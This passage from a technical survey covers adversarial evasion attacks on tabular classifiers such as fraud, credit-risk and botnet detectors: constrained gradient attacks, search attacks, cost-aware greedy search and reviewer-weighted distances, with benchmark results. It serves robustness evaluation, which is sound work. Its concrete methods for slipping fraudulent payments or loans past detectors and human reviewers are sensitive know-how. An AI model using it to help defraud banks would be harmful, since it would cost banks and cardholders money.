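The payment (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) from the earlier example has an amount of 500 euros, 5 payments in the past day and an account age that the attacker cannot change. If a higher amount and fewer payments both raise the loss, five steps of 0.02 in each of these two features would lead to (0.60, 0.10, 0.80), at an L2 distance of 0.14 from the original. With a limit of 0.10, Π shrinks the change to (0.071, −0.071, 0). The result is a payment of 571 euros from a card with 3.2 payments in the past day, which is impossible because the number of payments must be whole.

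Simonetto and colleagues built C-PGD (Constrained PGD), which subtracts the constraint penalties from the loss:

maximise ℓ(h(x′), y) − Σ penalty(x′, ωᵢ) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The gradient now has one part that points towards evasion and another that points towards feasibility. Only the convex penalties contribute to the second part. For the other constraints, a repair function overwrites feature values.

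The formula is a weighted sum with every weight set to 1, so it has the weakness described earlier and can rank an impossible record above a successful attack.

The table compares C-PGD with plain PGD and with PGD followed by a solver that looks for a nearby record satisfying the constraints. All three attacked the same neural networks as MoEvA2 did.

| Attack | Loans (LCLD): feasible | Evades | Joint success | Botnets (CTU-13): feasible | Evades | Joint success |
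|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |

On the loans, the penalties made most records feasible and barely reduced evasion. But only 45% of the loans that evaded the model were feasible, compared with 62% of all loans, so the two goals conflicted. On CTU-13, the penalties cut the evasion rate from 100% to 17.57% and produced no feasible flows.

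Doubling C-PGD's iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 hardly helped. Its joint success rate rose from 9.85% to 10.75% on the loans and stayed at zero on CTU-13. MoEvA2 had succeeded on nearly all of the same records, so adversarial examples existed that C-PGD failed to find.

### Why solving the constraints afterwards failed

The solver failed for different reasons on the two datasets. On CTU-13, its records were feasible but no longer evaded detection. A solver that finds the nearest feasible point without using the score can undo the changes that produced the evasion.

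On the loans, the solver returned a feasible record within the distance limit in only 2.43% of cases. A solution should always exist, because the original loan satisfies the constraints and is at distance zero. The solver evidently had trouble finding one, perhaps because seven of the ten relations are non-linear.

The attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues also corrects its records at the end, but its gradient stage already respects categories and ranges, so the solver only has to restore the relations between features. The gradient stage limits the largest change to any scaled feature and then reduces the number of features it changes. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), which uses this attack on kernel machines, describes the last stage as a projection that lets only certain features change, so the others keep the values that evaded the detector.

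### CAPGD's four changes

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* traces C-PGD's weakness to its handling of steps, constraints and starting points, and presents a stronger version called CAPGD (Constrained Adaptive PGD). It differs in four ways:

- The step size adapts to progress. It starts at 2ε, and the attack reviews it at fixed checkpoints. In a run of ten iterations, these fall after iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and at the end. The attack halves the step if the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint, or if the step stayed the same last time and the best loss has not improved since.
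- Each move has momentum. It combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which smooths out zigzags.
- A repair follows every iteration. Wherever a constraint has the form "feature = formula", the attack overwrites the feature with the formula's value.
- The attack runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the distance limit. The random start reduces the risk of getting stuck among infeasible records.

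If a step changes a loan's amount, for instance, the repair resets the instalment so that the next gradient step starts from a consistent loan. Repair can push a record beyond the distance limit, but the next iteration pulls it back. A final check rejects any record that still breaks a constraint or exceeds the limit.

C-PGD's published formula also includes a repair step at each iteration, so CAPGD improves on this step rather than introducing it. An earlier version of the work, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), also rounds whole-number features towards their original values, which keeps them within their permitted range. The 3.2 payments above would become 4.

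With a distance limit of 0.5, CAPGD cut the robust accuracy of the RLN network on loans from 68.3% to 0.2%, which means it found a feasible evasion for nearly every bad loan that RLN had caught. C-PGD left robust accuracy at 68.3%. Across four datasets and five network designs, CAPGD succeeded on every record where C-PGD or another gradient attack had succeeded, and on 6,597 more.

These results exaggerate the improvement, because C-PGD ran for only ten iterations in the comparison instead of its original 1,000. C-PGD's step starts at 0.1ε and shrinks tenfold at each of about seven stages. With ten iterations, each stage lasts only one iteration, so the steps are 0.1ε, 0.01ε, 0.001ε and so on. Together they can move a feature by only about 0.11ε, whereas CAPGD can cross the whole permitted region in its first step.

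Removing parts of CAPGD gives better evidence of what each one does. Without repair, robust accuracy on loans rises from 6.3% to 30.4% for TabNet and from 2.6% to 17.9% for VIME. On the phishing and medical data, repair makes no clear difference. Without the random start, TabTransformer's robust accuracy on loans rises from 27.1% to 38.0%. Without adaptive steps, TabNet's rises from 10.2% to 42.3% on the medical data. The experiment did not test momentum separately.

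### Conflicting gradients

CAPGD did not change the robust accuracy of any of the five networks on CTU-13. Simonetto and colleagues had already attributed C-PGD's failure on this dataset to its 360 constraints. Each constraint adds a gradient to the sum, and these gradients can point in different or even opposite directions.

Suppose three features describe the connections on one port: the smallest, largest and total number of bytes. The smallest cannot exceed the largest, and the largest cannot exceed the total. An attack has reached values of 510, 500 and 480, partly because a low total looks harmless. The penalty for breaking the first rule pushes the largest value up and the penalty for breaking the second pushes it down, so the two cancel out. The second penalty also pushes the total up, while the gradient for evasion pushes it down.

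CTU-13 also has two equalities that each involve 90 features and require one sum of packet counts to equal another. If all 90 features move by α to close a gap between the sums, the gap changes by 90α, so a step easily overshoots. CAPGD's repair does not help because it acts only on equalities with a single feature on the left.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* tested the role of the constraints by enforcing only some of them. The table shows robust accuracy under CAPGD. The ordering rules are inequalities like those in the example above.

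| Constraints enforced | VIME | TabNet | RLN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 packet-size rules | 0.0% | 31.4% | 75.3% |
| 10% of the 324 ordering rules | 11.3% | 43.0% | 85.2% |
| 25% of the ordering rules | 37.8% | 59.9% | 93.4% |
| 50% of the ordering rules | 93.2% | 84.5% | 94.9% |
| All ordering rules | 95.1% | 95.3% | 97.2% |
| All 360 constraints | 95.1% | 96.1% | 97.8% |

The gradient attack becomes less successful as more ordering rules apply. Conflicting gradients could explain this, but an attack that must satisfy more rules is also more likely to break at least one, and a single violation makes it fail.

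The constraints also don't explain every network's resistance. STG stayed at 95.3% in all these tests, and TabTransformer still had 94.3% when only the 34 packet-size rules applied. Something other than the number of constraints must protect these two networks or keep the attack from finding their weaknesses.

### Running the search only on the failures

CAPGD is fast but misses some feasible evasions, many of which the slower MoEvA2 finds. Across all datasets and networks, MoEvA2 broke 953 records that neither CAPGD nor a third attack, BF\*, could break, and CAPGD broke 477 that the other two could not. CAA (Constrained Adaptive Attack) therefore runs CAPGD on every record and MoEvA2 only on the records that CAPGD fails to break. The 2023 version ran C-PGD before both, but this step became unnecessary once CAPGD found everything that C-PGD could.

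The table gives robust accuracy and running time for a selection of the 20 combinations of network and dataset.

| Network and dataset | No attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA | Seconds: CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN, loans | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| VIME, loans | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 1 | 49 | 13 |
| TabTransformer, loans | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 5 | 124 | 83 |
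| STG, loans | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 3 | 60 | 57 |
| STG, phishing | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% | 2 | 90 | 73 |
| VIME, botnets | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 4 | 107 | 116 |
| TabNet, botnets | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7 | 157 | 182 |

CAA did at least as well as either of its parts in every combination. Only BF\*, which searches over features divided into bins, beat it anywhere. For STG on the loan data, BF\* reached 53.0%, compared with 53.6% for CAA, but took 191 seconds.

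The time saved depends on how many records the gradient stage breaks. If CAPGD takes time G, MoEvA2 takes time S for the full set, and CAPGD succeeds on a share p of the records, then CAA should take about

G + (1 − p) · S.

This is less than S whenever p exceeds G/S. For TabTransformer on loans, the break-even point is 5/124, or about 4%. CAPGD succeeded on 61% of the loans that this network had caught, so the formula gives about 53 seconds. The measured time was 83 seconds, which suggests that part of the search's running time does not shrink with the number of records.

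CAA was faster than MoEvA2 in all 15 combinations outside CTU-13, though sometimes by only a few seconds. On CTU-13, p is zero, so the first stage only adds time. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* reports this overhead as less than 14%, but the times for TabNet, 157 seconds for MoEvA2 and 182 for CAA, imply 16%. For most evaluations, this small delay is worth accepting to avoid guessing in advance which attack will work.

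### When robustness reflects a weak attack

Changing one part of the attack budget at a time helps show whether a low success rate comes from a robust detector or a weak attack.

On CTU-13, the distance limit had little effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 5.0 left RLN's robust accuracy under CAA at 94.0% and lowered VIME's only from 40.8% to 34.0%. Raising the number of gradient iterations from 5 to 100 had no effect. Only the longer search described earlier reduced both networks' robust accuracy to nearly zero. An evaluator who had varied only the distance limit would have concluded that RLN was robust. On the phishing data, by contrast, raising the limit from 0.25 to 5.0 lowered STG's robust accuracy from 81.4% to zero.

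Some results can only be failures of the attack. STG's robust accuracy on loans rose from 38.5% to 48.9% when the distance limit increased from 1.0 to 5.0, but a larger limit cannot make a detector safer, because any record within 1.0 is also within 5.0. One likely cause of the failure, which *Constrained Adaptive Attack* lists as a limitation, is that range limits and relations between features can contradict each other far from the original record.

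A longer search can also lose successful attacks. For TabTransformer on loans, robust accuracy was 7.9% after 100 generations but 10.5% after 1,000. MoEvA2 can discard working attacks when the first Pareto front outgrows the population. With a population ten times larger, the success rate kept rising, but the search took 3.4 times as long. Saving each successful record as soon as it appears would prevent these losses with less computation.

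Another check is to test a model on attacks made against other models, as *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* did with CAA's records. On loans, a direct attack on a random forest, for which CAA has only its search stage, left 27.5% robust accuracy, while records made against the VIME network left just 6.5%. The forest had looked safer than it was because the search worked poorly against it. The direct attack on STG lowered its robust accuracy on loans to 52.6%, and no other model's records lowered it below 59.8%, so STG's resistance is less likely to come from an uninformative gradient alone.

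Accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. The best available estimate is the share of records that the model still classifies correctly under every attack tried, including attacks generated against other models.

### Adding constraints to existing attacks

C-PGD and CAPGD build the constraints into one particular attack. *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees* (Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud, 2025) presents an algorithm, TCGE (Tabular Constraint Guaranteed Evasion), that adapts existing unconstrained attacks. It applies as much of the attack's change as the constraints allow. In the earlier botnet example, a flow of 10 packets can hold at most 15,000 bytes. If an attack would raise the byte count to 16,000 without changing the packet count, TCGE could raise it only to 15,000.

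TCGE handles linear and non-linear relations and works with white-box and black-box attacks. Alhussien and colleagues tested it in four domains and report that it added little running time and outperformed an attack designed for constrained tables. They describe the resulting records as guaranteed to be valid and evasive. An algorithm can guarantee validity by never leaving the feasible region, but some records may have no feasible evasion within reach, so it can't guarantee evasion for every record. An equality such as the instalment formula also prevents the algorithm from changing the loan amount alone, so it has to change dependent features together.

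In 2026, Silva and colleagues similarly modified two black-box attacks from image research, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, by adding a step that keeps categories valid. They found that the step took little extra time, and that Boundary Attack produced records closer to the originals than HopSkipJump did. Neither attack needs a gradient, so both can test tree ensembles. The 2026 fraud benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, described in a later section, includes repair after each attack step as one of its protocols.

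Nishad and colleagues extended their adaptive weights to universal perturbations, where a single change must work for many records. Gradients then conflict between records as well as between constraints, and each combination of record and constraint gets its own weights. Compared with the strongest alternative on each dataset, success rates rose by 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points and running time fell by a factor of at least 45.

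Exact formulas between features limit which universal changes are feasible. Adding 1,000 dollars to a loan at 1% a month raises the monthly instalment by 33.21 dollars if the loan runs for 36 months and by 22.24 dollars if it runs for 60. No single pair of changes to amount and instalment therefore satisfies the formula for both loans, unless the rule has a generous tolerance.

### Tests on tabular foundation models

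*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* ran CAPGD and CAA against two of these pretrained models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with full access to their weights and to the labelled examples they use for prediction. The last column shows the lowest robust accuracy on adversarial records made against another model.

| Model and dataset | No attack | CAPGD | CAA | Best transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
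| TabPFNv2, loans | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% | 9.9% (from VIME) |
| TabICL, loans | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% | 8.8% (from VIME) |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% | 62.5% (from XGBoost) |
| TabICL, phishing | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% | 17.5% (from RLN) |

TabICL looks robust on phishing data when tested with only the gradient attack. Adding the search removes most of that robustness, and adversarial records made against the much simpler RLN network reduce it slightly more. CAA's figures on phishing are still provisional, because robust accuracy more than halved for both models when the search went from 50 to 200 generations. The study left out CTU-13 because its 756 features exceed the models' limit of 500, so these models have not been tested under the constraints that made CAPGD fail.

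For network traffic, Nassiri and colleagues used a simpler gradient attack without domain constraints. They trained a small neural network to imitate each detector, which let them use gradients even against XGBoost, and then tested the attacks on the real detector. They also included a useful control, random noise of the same maximum size. On a dataset of traffic from smart devices, with the largest changes allowed, the attack evaded XGBoost on 64.7% of records, compared with 26.1% for noise.

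For TabICL on another intrusion dataset, CIC-IDS2017, the attack beat random noise by 35.1 percentage points at the smallest budget but by only 0.6 at the largest. A high evasion rate at the largest budget is therefore weak evidence that the attack is effective, because random changes of that size work almost as well. The same comparison with noise would suit feasible attacks if the random changes went through the same repair and constraint checks.

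## Measuring the size of a change by cost, scrutiny and gain

Most of the attacks described so far limit or minimise the distance between the altered record and the original. For a payment, distance is only a rough proxy for how hard a change is for the attacker to make.

Suppose a fraudster can change either the type of device or the type of card behind a payment. With one-hot encoding, either change switches one column off and another on, which gives an L2 distance of √2. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) puts the cost of changing the device type at 10 cents and that of a new card at about 20 dollars. The new card therefore costs about 200 times as much for the same distance, and using it for a payment of 15 dollars would lose the fraudster about 5 dollars. Changing a risk class that the bank assigns would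 also give a distance of √2, but the fraudster can't make that change.

Researchers have tried two replacements for plain distance. One weights each feature by how closely a human reviewer is likely to examine it, and the other measures the attacker's financial costs and gains.

### Weighting features by importance

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, consider a loan applicant who gives false information. A loan officer would look hard at the applicant's income and hardly at all at the number of pets, so the applicant does better to lie about the pets. Their attack, LowProFool, measures how noticeable a change r is by

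‖v ⊙ r‖,

where v holds an importance weight for each feature and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. With weights of 0.9 for income and 0.1 for pets, a change of 0.10 in income counts as 0.09, while a change of 0.40 in pets counts as only 0.04.

The attack minimises ℓ + λ‖v ⊙ r‖, where ℓ is the model's loss for the class the attacker wants, λ is a constant, r is the change to the record, and v contains a weight for each feature. It follows the gradient, clips each feature to its observed range after every step, and returns the successful record with the smallest weighted change. Ballet's team had no loan officers to ask, so they set each feature's weight by how strongly the feature correlates with the outcome.

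They attacked neural networks trained on four credit datasets and compared LowProFool with DeepFool, an image attack that looks for the smallest L2 change.

| Dataset | Success: LowProFool | DeepFool | Mean L2: LowProFool | DeepFool | Weighted: LowProFool | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94.0% | 100% | 0.344 | 0.210 | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 85.6% | 99.6% | 0.061 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
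| Australian Credit | 96.8% | 100% | 0.710 | 0.500 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

LowProFool moved records 1.7 times as far as DeepFool on average, but mostly along features with low weights. The weighted columns are weak evidence that a person would notice LowProFool's changes less, because they measure the quantity that LowProFool minimises and DeepFool does not. On the Australian data, the weighted change was also nearly four times the distance from an applicant to the most similar other applicant. The experiment dropped unordered categories and treated whole numbers as continuous, so many of the altered records may not have been feasible.

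Ballet and colleagues attribute the attack's success to a mismatch between the features the model relies on and those an expert considers important. Lying about pets, for example, works only because the model gives them weight.

### Weighting the fields that reviewers check

Many fraud systems send risky transactions to a person for review. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, a 2021 study from Sony, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues adapted three existing black-box attacks (Boundary, HopSkipJump and ZOO) to account for this review. Their public test case was German Credit, which has 700 accepted and 300 rejected loan applications. They treated the rejected applications as frauds and trained an XGBoost model to catch them.

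The attacks at first failed on every application because they used the wrong decision threshold. The toolkit that supplied them assumed a threshold of 0.5, but detectors for rare events usually need a much lower one. At 0.5, the model caught 38.1% of the bad applications in the validation data. Cartella's team lowered the threshold to 0.192, which raised this to 95.2% but reduced the share of flagged applications that were bad from 66.6% to 42.6%. An attack that stops once the score falls below 0.5 may return a record scoring 0.40, which the model still rejects. Once the attacks used the real threshold, all three succeeded on 100% of the frauds. An evaluator could easily have mistaken the earlier 0%, which came from an error in the test, for robustness.

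Cartella's team also had to replace ZOO's loss function with max(h(x′) − t, −κ), the one-score version of Carlini and Wagner's term given earlier, so that the loss kept falling until the score reached the real threshold.

Many of the successful records were still impossible. With HopSkipJump, 87.0% of the values were unrealistic, compared with 47.6% for Boundary and 1.6% for ZOO. Rounding integer features to whole numbers, removing negative values and restoring one-hot categories brought all three figures to zero without lowering the success rate.

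The next step was a distance that takes reviewers into account. It multiplies the change in each feature by a weight:

- α + βv if reviewers check the feature;
- β(1 − v) if they do not.

Here v is the feature's importance to the model, from 0 to 1, and α and β are constants. With both constants at 0.5, the weights for an important feature (v = 0.8) and an unimportant one (v = 0.2) are:

| | Important to the model | Unimportant |
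|---|---|---|
| Checked by reviewers | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Not checked | 0.1 | 0.4 |

LowProFool avoids important features, whereas this measure steers the attack towards features that are important to the model but not to the reviewer. An unchecked feature with v = 1 has a weight of zero, so the attack can change it by any amount without adding to the measured size of the change.

Cartella and colleagues assumed that reviewers check 10 of the 20 fields, including the loan's purpose and amount. In a final run, they also held constant four fields that an applicant cannot easily change, such as age and credit history. The table gives the number of changes to checked fields across all the altered applications.

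| Measure of distance | Boundary | HopSkipJump | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary norm | 592 | 554 | 159 |
| Reviewer-weighted norm | 214 | 465 | 133 |
| Reviewer-weighted norm, four fields fixed | 228 | 418 | 153 |

Across the 82 applications in the test set that the model had correctly flagged, the number of checked fields Boundary changed fell by 64%, from about seven per application to between two and three. The other two attacks improved by only 16%. ZOO with an ordinary norm changed fewer checked fields than Boundary did with the special norm, so the choice of attack mattered more than the choice of norm.

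In one case, ZOO changed a single field, the status of the applicant's checking account, and the score fell from 0.275 to 0.127. A reviewer might well miss this change, but a lender that looks up the account would catch it, however small. A field's weight should therefore also depend on whether anyone can verify it.

Cartella's team then tested an unnamed fraud system in daily use. They trained a substitute model, altered 44 fraudulent transactions to evade it, and submitted them to the real system. The risk score fell for 35 of the 44, and the system automatically accepted 6 (13.6%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6% to 27%. The result is rare evidence that such attacks can transfer to a deployed detector. It does not show that the reviewer-weighted norm fools reviewers, because no reviewer saw the six accepted transactions.

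### A cost budget or a profit margin

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso judge a change by whether the attacker can afford it, rather than by who would notice it. Researchers were already looking for the cheapest way to evade detection in 2005, but they largely switched to measuring changes by mathematical distance once image classifiers became the main target.

Their cost function c(x, x′) adds up a price for each changed feature. Unlike a norm, it can charge more for raising a value than for lowering it, and it handles categories as easily as numbers. It can also follow a curve. For a credit score between 0 and 1, they imagine an applicant who pays to share the credit of someone with a perfect score, which moves the applicant's score halfway to 1. Going from x to x′ then costs

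C · log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′)),

with C set at 10,000 dollars for illustration. Raising the score from 0.50 to 0.75 costs the same as raising it from 0.90 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large.

A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed budget ε and looks for a feasible record x′ such that

h(x′) < t and c(x, x′) ≤ ε.

A utility-bounded attacker wants a profit of at least τ. If g(x′) is the gain from a successful attack, the second condition becomes

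g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ.

When the attack cannot change the gain, this is the same as c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ. Each payment then has its own budget, and the attacker will spend more to get a larger payment through.

In an invented example with three fraudulent payments, changing the device costs 10 cents, a new email domain costs 20 cents and a new card costs 20 dollars. The gain from each payment is its amount.

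| Payment | Cheapest evasion | Cost | Profit | Budget of $10 | Budget of $30 | Profit of at least $0 | Profit of at least $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | Card | $20.00 | −$5.00 | No | Yes | No | No |
| $50 | Device and email | $0.30 | $49.70 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| $500 | Card and device | $20.10 | $479.90 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A test with a budget of 10 dollars would miss the most profitable attack. A 30-dollar budget would include it, but would also count the 15-dollar payment, on which the attacker loses money. The profit condition excludes that payment and keeps the most profitable attack. CoEvA2 also rewarded larger overdrafts, but as one term in a weighted sum that included no monetary costs.

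The weak point of measuring a change by its cost is the price assigned to it. For example, a fraudster who buys one card may use it for several payments, which would lower the cost of each. Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only lower bounds on the prices. A detector that withstands an attacker who can make changes cheaply also withstands one who pays more for the same changes.

### Searching for cheap evasions

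Kireev's team turn the attack into a search over a graph. Each node is a feasible record. An edge joins two records that differ in one feature, and its length is the cost of changing that feature. Continuous features can take only values on a grid. The full graph would be enormous, so the algorithm builds only the parts it visits.

The attack tests every affordable single change to the current record and picks the one that lowers the fraud score most per dollar. It repeats this until the record evades the detector or no affordable change remains. The attack needs only the detector's scores, so it also works on tree ensembles.

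Suppose a payment scores 0.80 and the threshold is 0.50. A new email domain would lower the score to 0.70, a new device to 0.76 and a new card to 0.30. The score falls by 0.50 per dollar for the email, 0.40 for the device and 0.025 for the card. The search ranks changes by this ratio, so it changes the email first and then the device. The score is still above the threshold, so the search adds the card, for a total of 20.30 dollars. The card alone would have been enough, at 20 dollars.

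Uniform-cost search avoids this by examining records in order of total cost, so the first evasion it finds is the cheapest, but it may have to examine far more records. The greedy search's evasions cost 3% more than this minimum on average against the neural network TabNet, and 1.8 times the minimum on average across all the models tested. The median evasion matched the minimum, but a few cost over 100 times as much.

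*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) uses uniform-cost search to calculate the exact minimum cost for a phishing site to evade detection. Its attackers can only remove suspicious features, because changes in the other direction have infinite cost. Allowing more kinds of change could only lower the minimum, so the study treats its threat model as a lower bound on what attackers can do.

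### What the attacks cost and earned

Kireev's team tested logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and TabNet. In the IEEE-CIS payment data, the attacker could change the three fields priced above. In TwitterBot, a dataset of about 3,400 accounts, the attacker could buy older accounts, likes and retweets to make a bot look human. The success rates below are averages over the three models.

| Attacker's limit | Payments (IEEE-CIS) | Bot accounts (TwitterBot) |
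|---|---|---|
| Smaller budget | 45.3% ($10) | 80.2% ($1,000) |
| Larger budget | 56.6% ($30) | 85.4% ($10,000) |
| Must at least break even | 56.2% | 21.6% |

An attacker with a budget of 10 dollars cannot afford a new card, so the 45.3% of payments that evaded detection did so through changes costing at most 30 cents. Allowing a new card raised that share by only 11 percentage points. Norms cannot show this because they count changing the device and changing the card equally.

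Whether the attacker has a budget of 30 dollars or must break even makes little difference for payments but a large difference for bots, because most of the affordable bot evasions cost more than they earn. However, the study uses an account's number of followers as its gain, which in effect values each follower at one dollar. If followers were worth more, more of the attacks would break even.

The greedy search reportedly succeeded on 68.2% of payments with no cost limit, which is inconsistent with the other results. Changing all three fields costs only 20.30 dollars, which a 30-dollar budget already allows, so removing the limit should not raise the success rate. Versions of the search that kept 10 or 100 candidates at each step succeeded on 56.0% and 56.5% of payments without a limit, which agrees with the result for 30 dollars.

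Nearly every payment could be altered to evade TabNet, with an average profit of about 125 dollars. Attacks on logistic regression succeeded less often, by at least 50 percentage points, but that model classified only 62% of ordinary payments correctly. Letting the attacker also raise the payment amount, at a cost of one dollar per extra dollar, made no substantial difference, which is unsurprising because each increase adds as much to the cost as to the gain.

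The third dataset, HomeCredit, holds about 300,000 loan applications. Average profits on this dataset were between 400,000 and 600,000 dollars because the study counts the whole loan as gain. This assumption fits a borrower who never intends to repay, but overstates the gain for one who repays part of the loan before defaulting.

All three tests used simple feasibility rules, which required numbers to be positive and categories to be valid. Kireev's team avoided features that depend on one another, so the tests left out rules like the loan instalment formula. The team also used the same costs to train more robust detectors, which a later section covers.

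### The dispute over imperceptibility

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, defend the idea that an attack should be hard to notice. They argue that people spot a changed value in a table more easily than a changed pixel, so tabular attacks need stricter standards than image attacks. Three of their seven standards are the familiar constraints on mutability, structure and relations. The other four are the distance between the original and altered records, the number of changed features, how well the altered record fits the usual pattern of the data, and a measure that penalises changes to features that normally vary little.

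For the fit with the data, they use the Mahalanobis distance,

√((x′ − x) V⁻¹ (x′ − x)ᵀ),

where V records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Take two features, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.10, but raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 gives 0.45. The L2 distance is 0.14 in both cases. The second change is more suspicious because it goes against the usual pattern.

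Later work builds on these standards. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) scores five attacks on effectiveness and imperceptibility across eleven datasets. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) argues that attacks limited only by a norm often produce statistical outliers, which could make the attacks detectable as anomalies.

Kireev's team reject imperceptibility as the main requirement. They argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is perceptible. Even where the question has a clear answer, it may not matter, because a fraudster who raises a payment from 200 to 2,000 dollars and still evades the detector does more damage than one who raises it to 201. They therefore count any feasible, affordable evasion as a threat, even if the change alters the record's true class.

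That last claim holds better for fraud than for credit. A payment with a stolen card is fraud whatever device the thief uses. But a loan applicant who really earns more may have become a safer borrower, and if so, approving the loan is correct. Anyone testing a credit model therefore has to know whether the applicant's circumstances changed or only the information on the application.

The argument from human reviewers, which He et al. illustrate with two patient records side by side, also has a gap. A fraud reviewer normally sees only the altered payment, without the original for comparison. A record that looks odd in itself could raise suspicion, but distance from the original does not measure that oddness. Even the Mahalanobis formula above compares the altered record with the original, not with typical records. Distance matters more when a rejected applicant tries again and the lender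 still has the first application.

Studies have not consistently followed either side. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 34 of the 53 studies in their review use a norm as an attack objective, probably because the methods come from image research and no standard alternative exists. They also report the view that plausibility should be judged on the real object, such as the web page, since a large change in the features may be barely visible there. *TabularBench* keeps the L2 norm because nobody had tested the proposed alternatives against human judgement or compared them with one another.

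Ben-Tov and colleagues look for a compromise that doesn't require pricing each change, because prices set by hand for one domain don't carry over to others. Their attack caps the change to each numerical feature, at 1/30 of its range in the main experiments, which limits the effort spent on any one feature. It also changes as few features as possible, which limits how many kinds of effort the attacker needs. But a new device and a new card each count as one changed feature, even though one costs 10 cents and the other 20 dollars.

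Kireev's team suggest measuring scrutiny in money too, by subtracting the expected loss from being caught from the attacker's gain. Suppose two changes would each get a 500-dollar payment past the detector. A new card costs 20 dollars and reviewers catch 10% of such payments, so the expected profit is 0.9 × 500 − 20 = 430 dollars. A new device and email domain cost 30 cents, but reviewers catch 30% because the combination is unfamiliar, so the expected profit is 349.70 dollars and the card is the better choice. A bank could estimate such detection rates by mixing altered payments into its reviewers' normal work, but neither Ballet's team nor Cartella's did this.

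## Fraud and credit-risk detectors

A payment company can stop or review only a small share of its payments, because every intervention inconveniences legitimate customers. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 0.5% for the payment provider Ant International. A fraudster therefore only needs to keep a payment out of the 0.5% scored as riskiest.

Attackers also have limited control over the inputs to fraud and credit-risk detectors. The bank fills in many fields itself, such as risk ratings. Many other fields summarise past payments, so a fraudster can change them only indirectly.

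### Measuring detection when fraud is rare

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is a poor measure of a detector when fraud is rare. In the card dataset CCFD, 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, or 170 in 100,000. A detector that never raises an alarm catches no fraud but is 99.83% accurate. A detector that flags 300 of those 100,000 payments and catches 120 of the frauds is more useful, but it makes 230 errors (180 false alarms and 50 missed frauds), so its accuracy is only 99.77%.

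Precision and recall describe the useful detector better. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 120 of 300, or 40%. Recall is the share of frauds that the detector flags, here 120 of 170, or 71%. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to the fraud rate for a random one.

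A PR-AUC of 0.3 is far better than chance on CCFD, where a random classifier scores 0.0017, but much closer to chance on the Lending Club loans (LCLD), where a fifth of borrowers default and a random classifier scores 0.20.

PR-AUC also covers thresholds that no bank would use, so companies often measure recall at a fixed budget instead. In a live test at Ant International, Han and colleagues found that their new model placed 29.79% of risky transactions in the top 0.5%, compared with 7.39% for the previous tree-based system. With such a budget, the threshold t depends on the other payments' scores. If many fraudsters lower their scores at once, t falls, and some payments that would have evaded a fixed threshold are caught.

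### Features built from past payments

A fraudster chooses the amount, time, card and device for a payment, but the detector mostly reads aggregates, such as the number of payments from an account in the past day. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues pointed out that conventional attacks return altered aggregates that real payments might not be able to produce.

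The attack by Carminati's team first proposes ordinary payments, then computes the aggregates from a month of the victim's history and keeps the payments that a substitute detector accepts. The team tested it on two sets of real bank transactions with synthetic fraud added. It evaded detection 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the detector, and extra knowledge of the system helped little unless the attacker knew everything about it.

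The attacker needs the victim's payment history, and getting it takes malware or stolen login details. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue in *FRAUD-RLA* that stealing a card is much easier than spying on its owner's past payments, so attacks that need the history are harder to carry out on a large scale.

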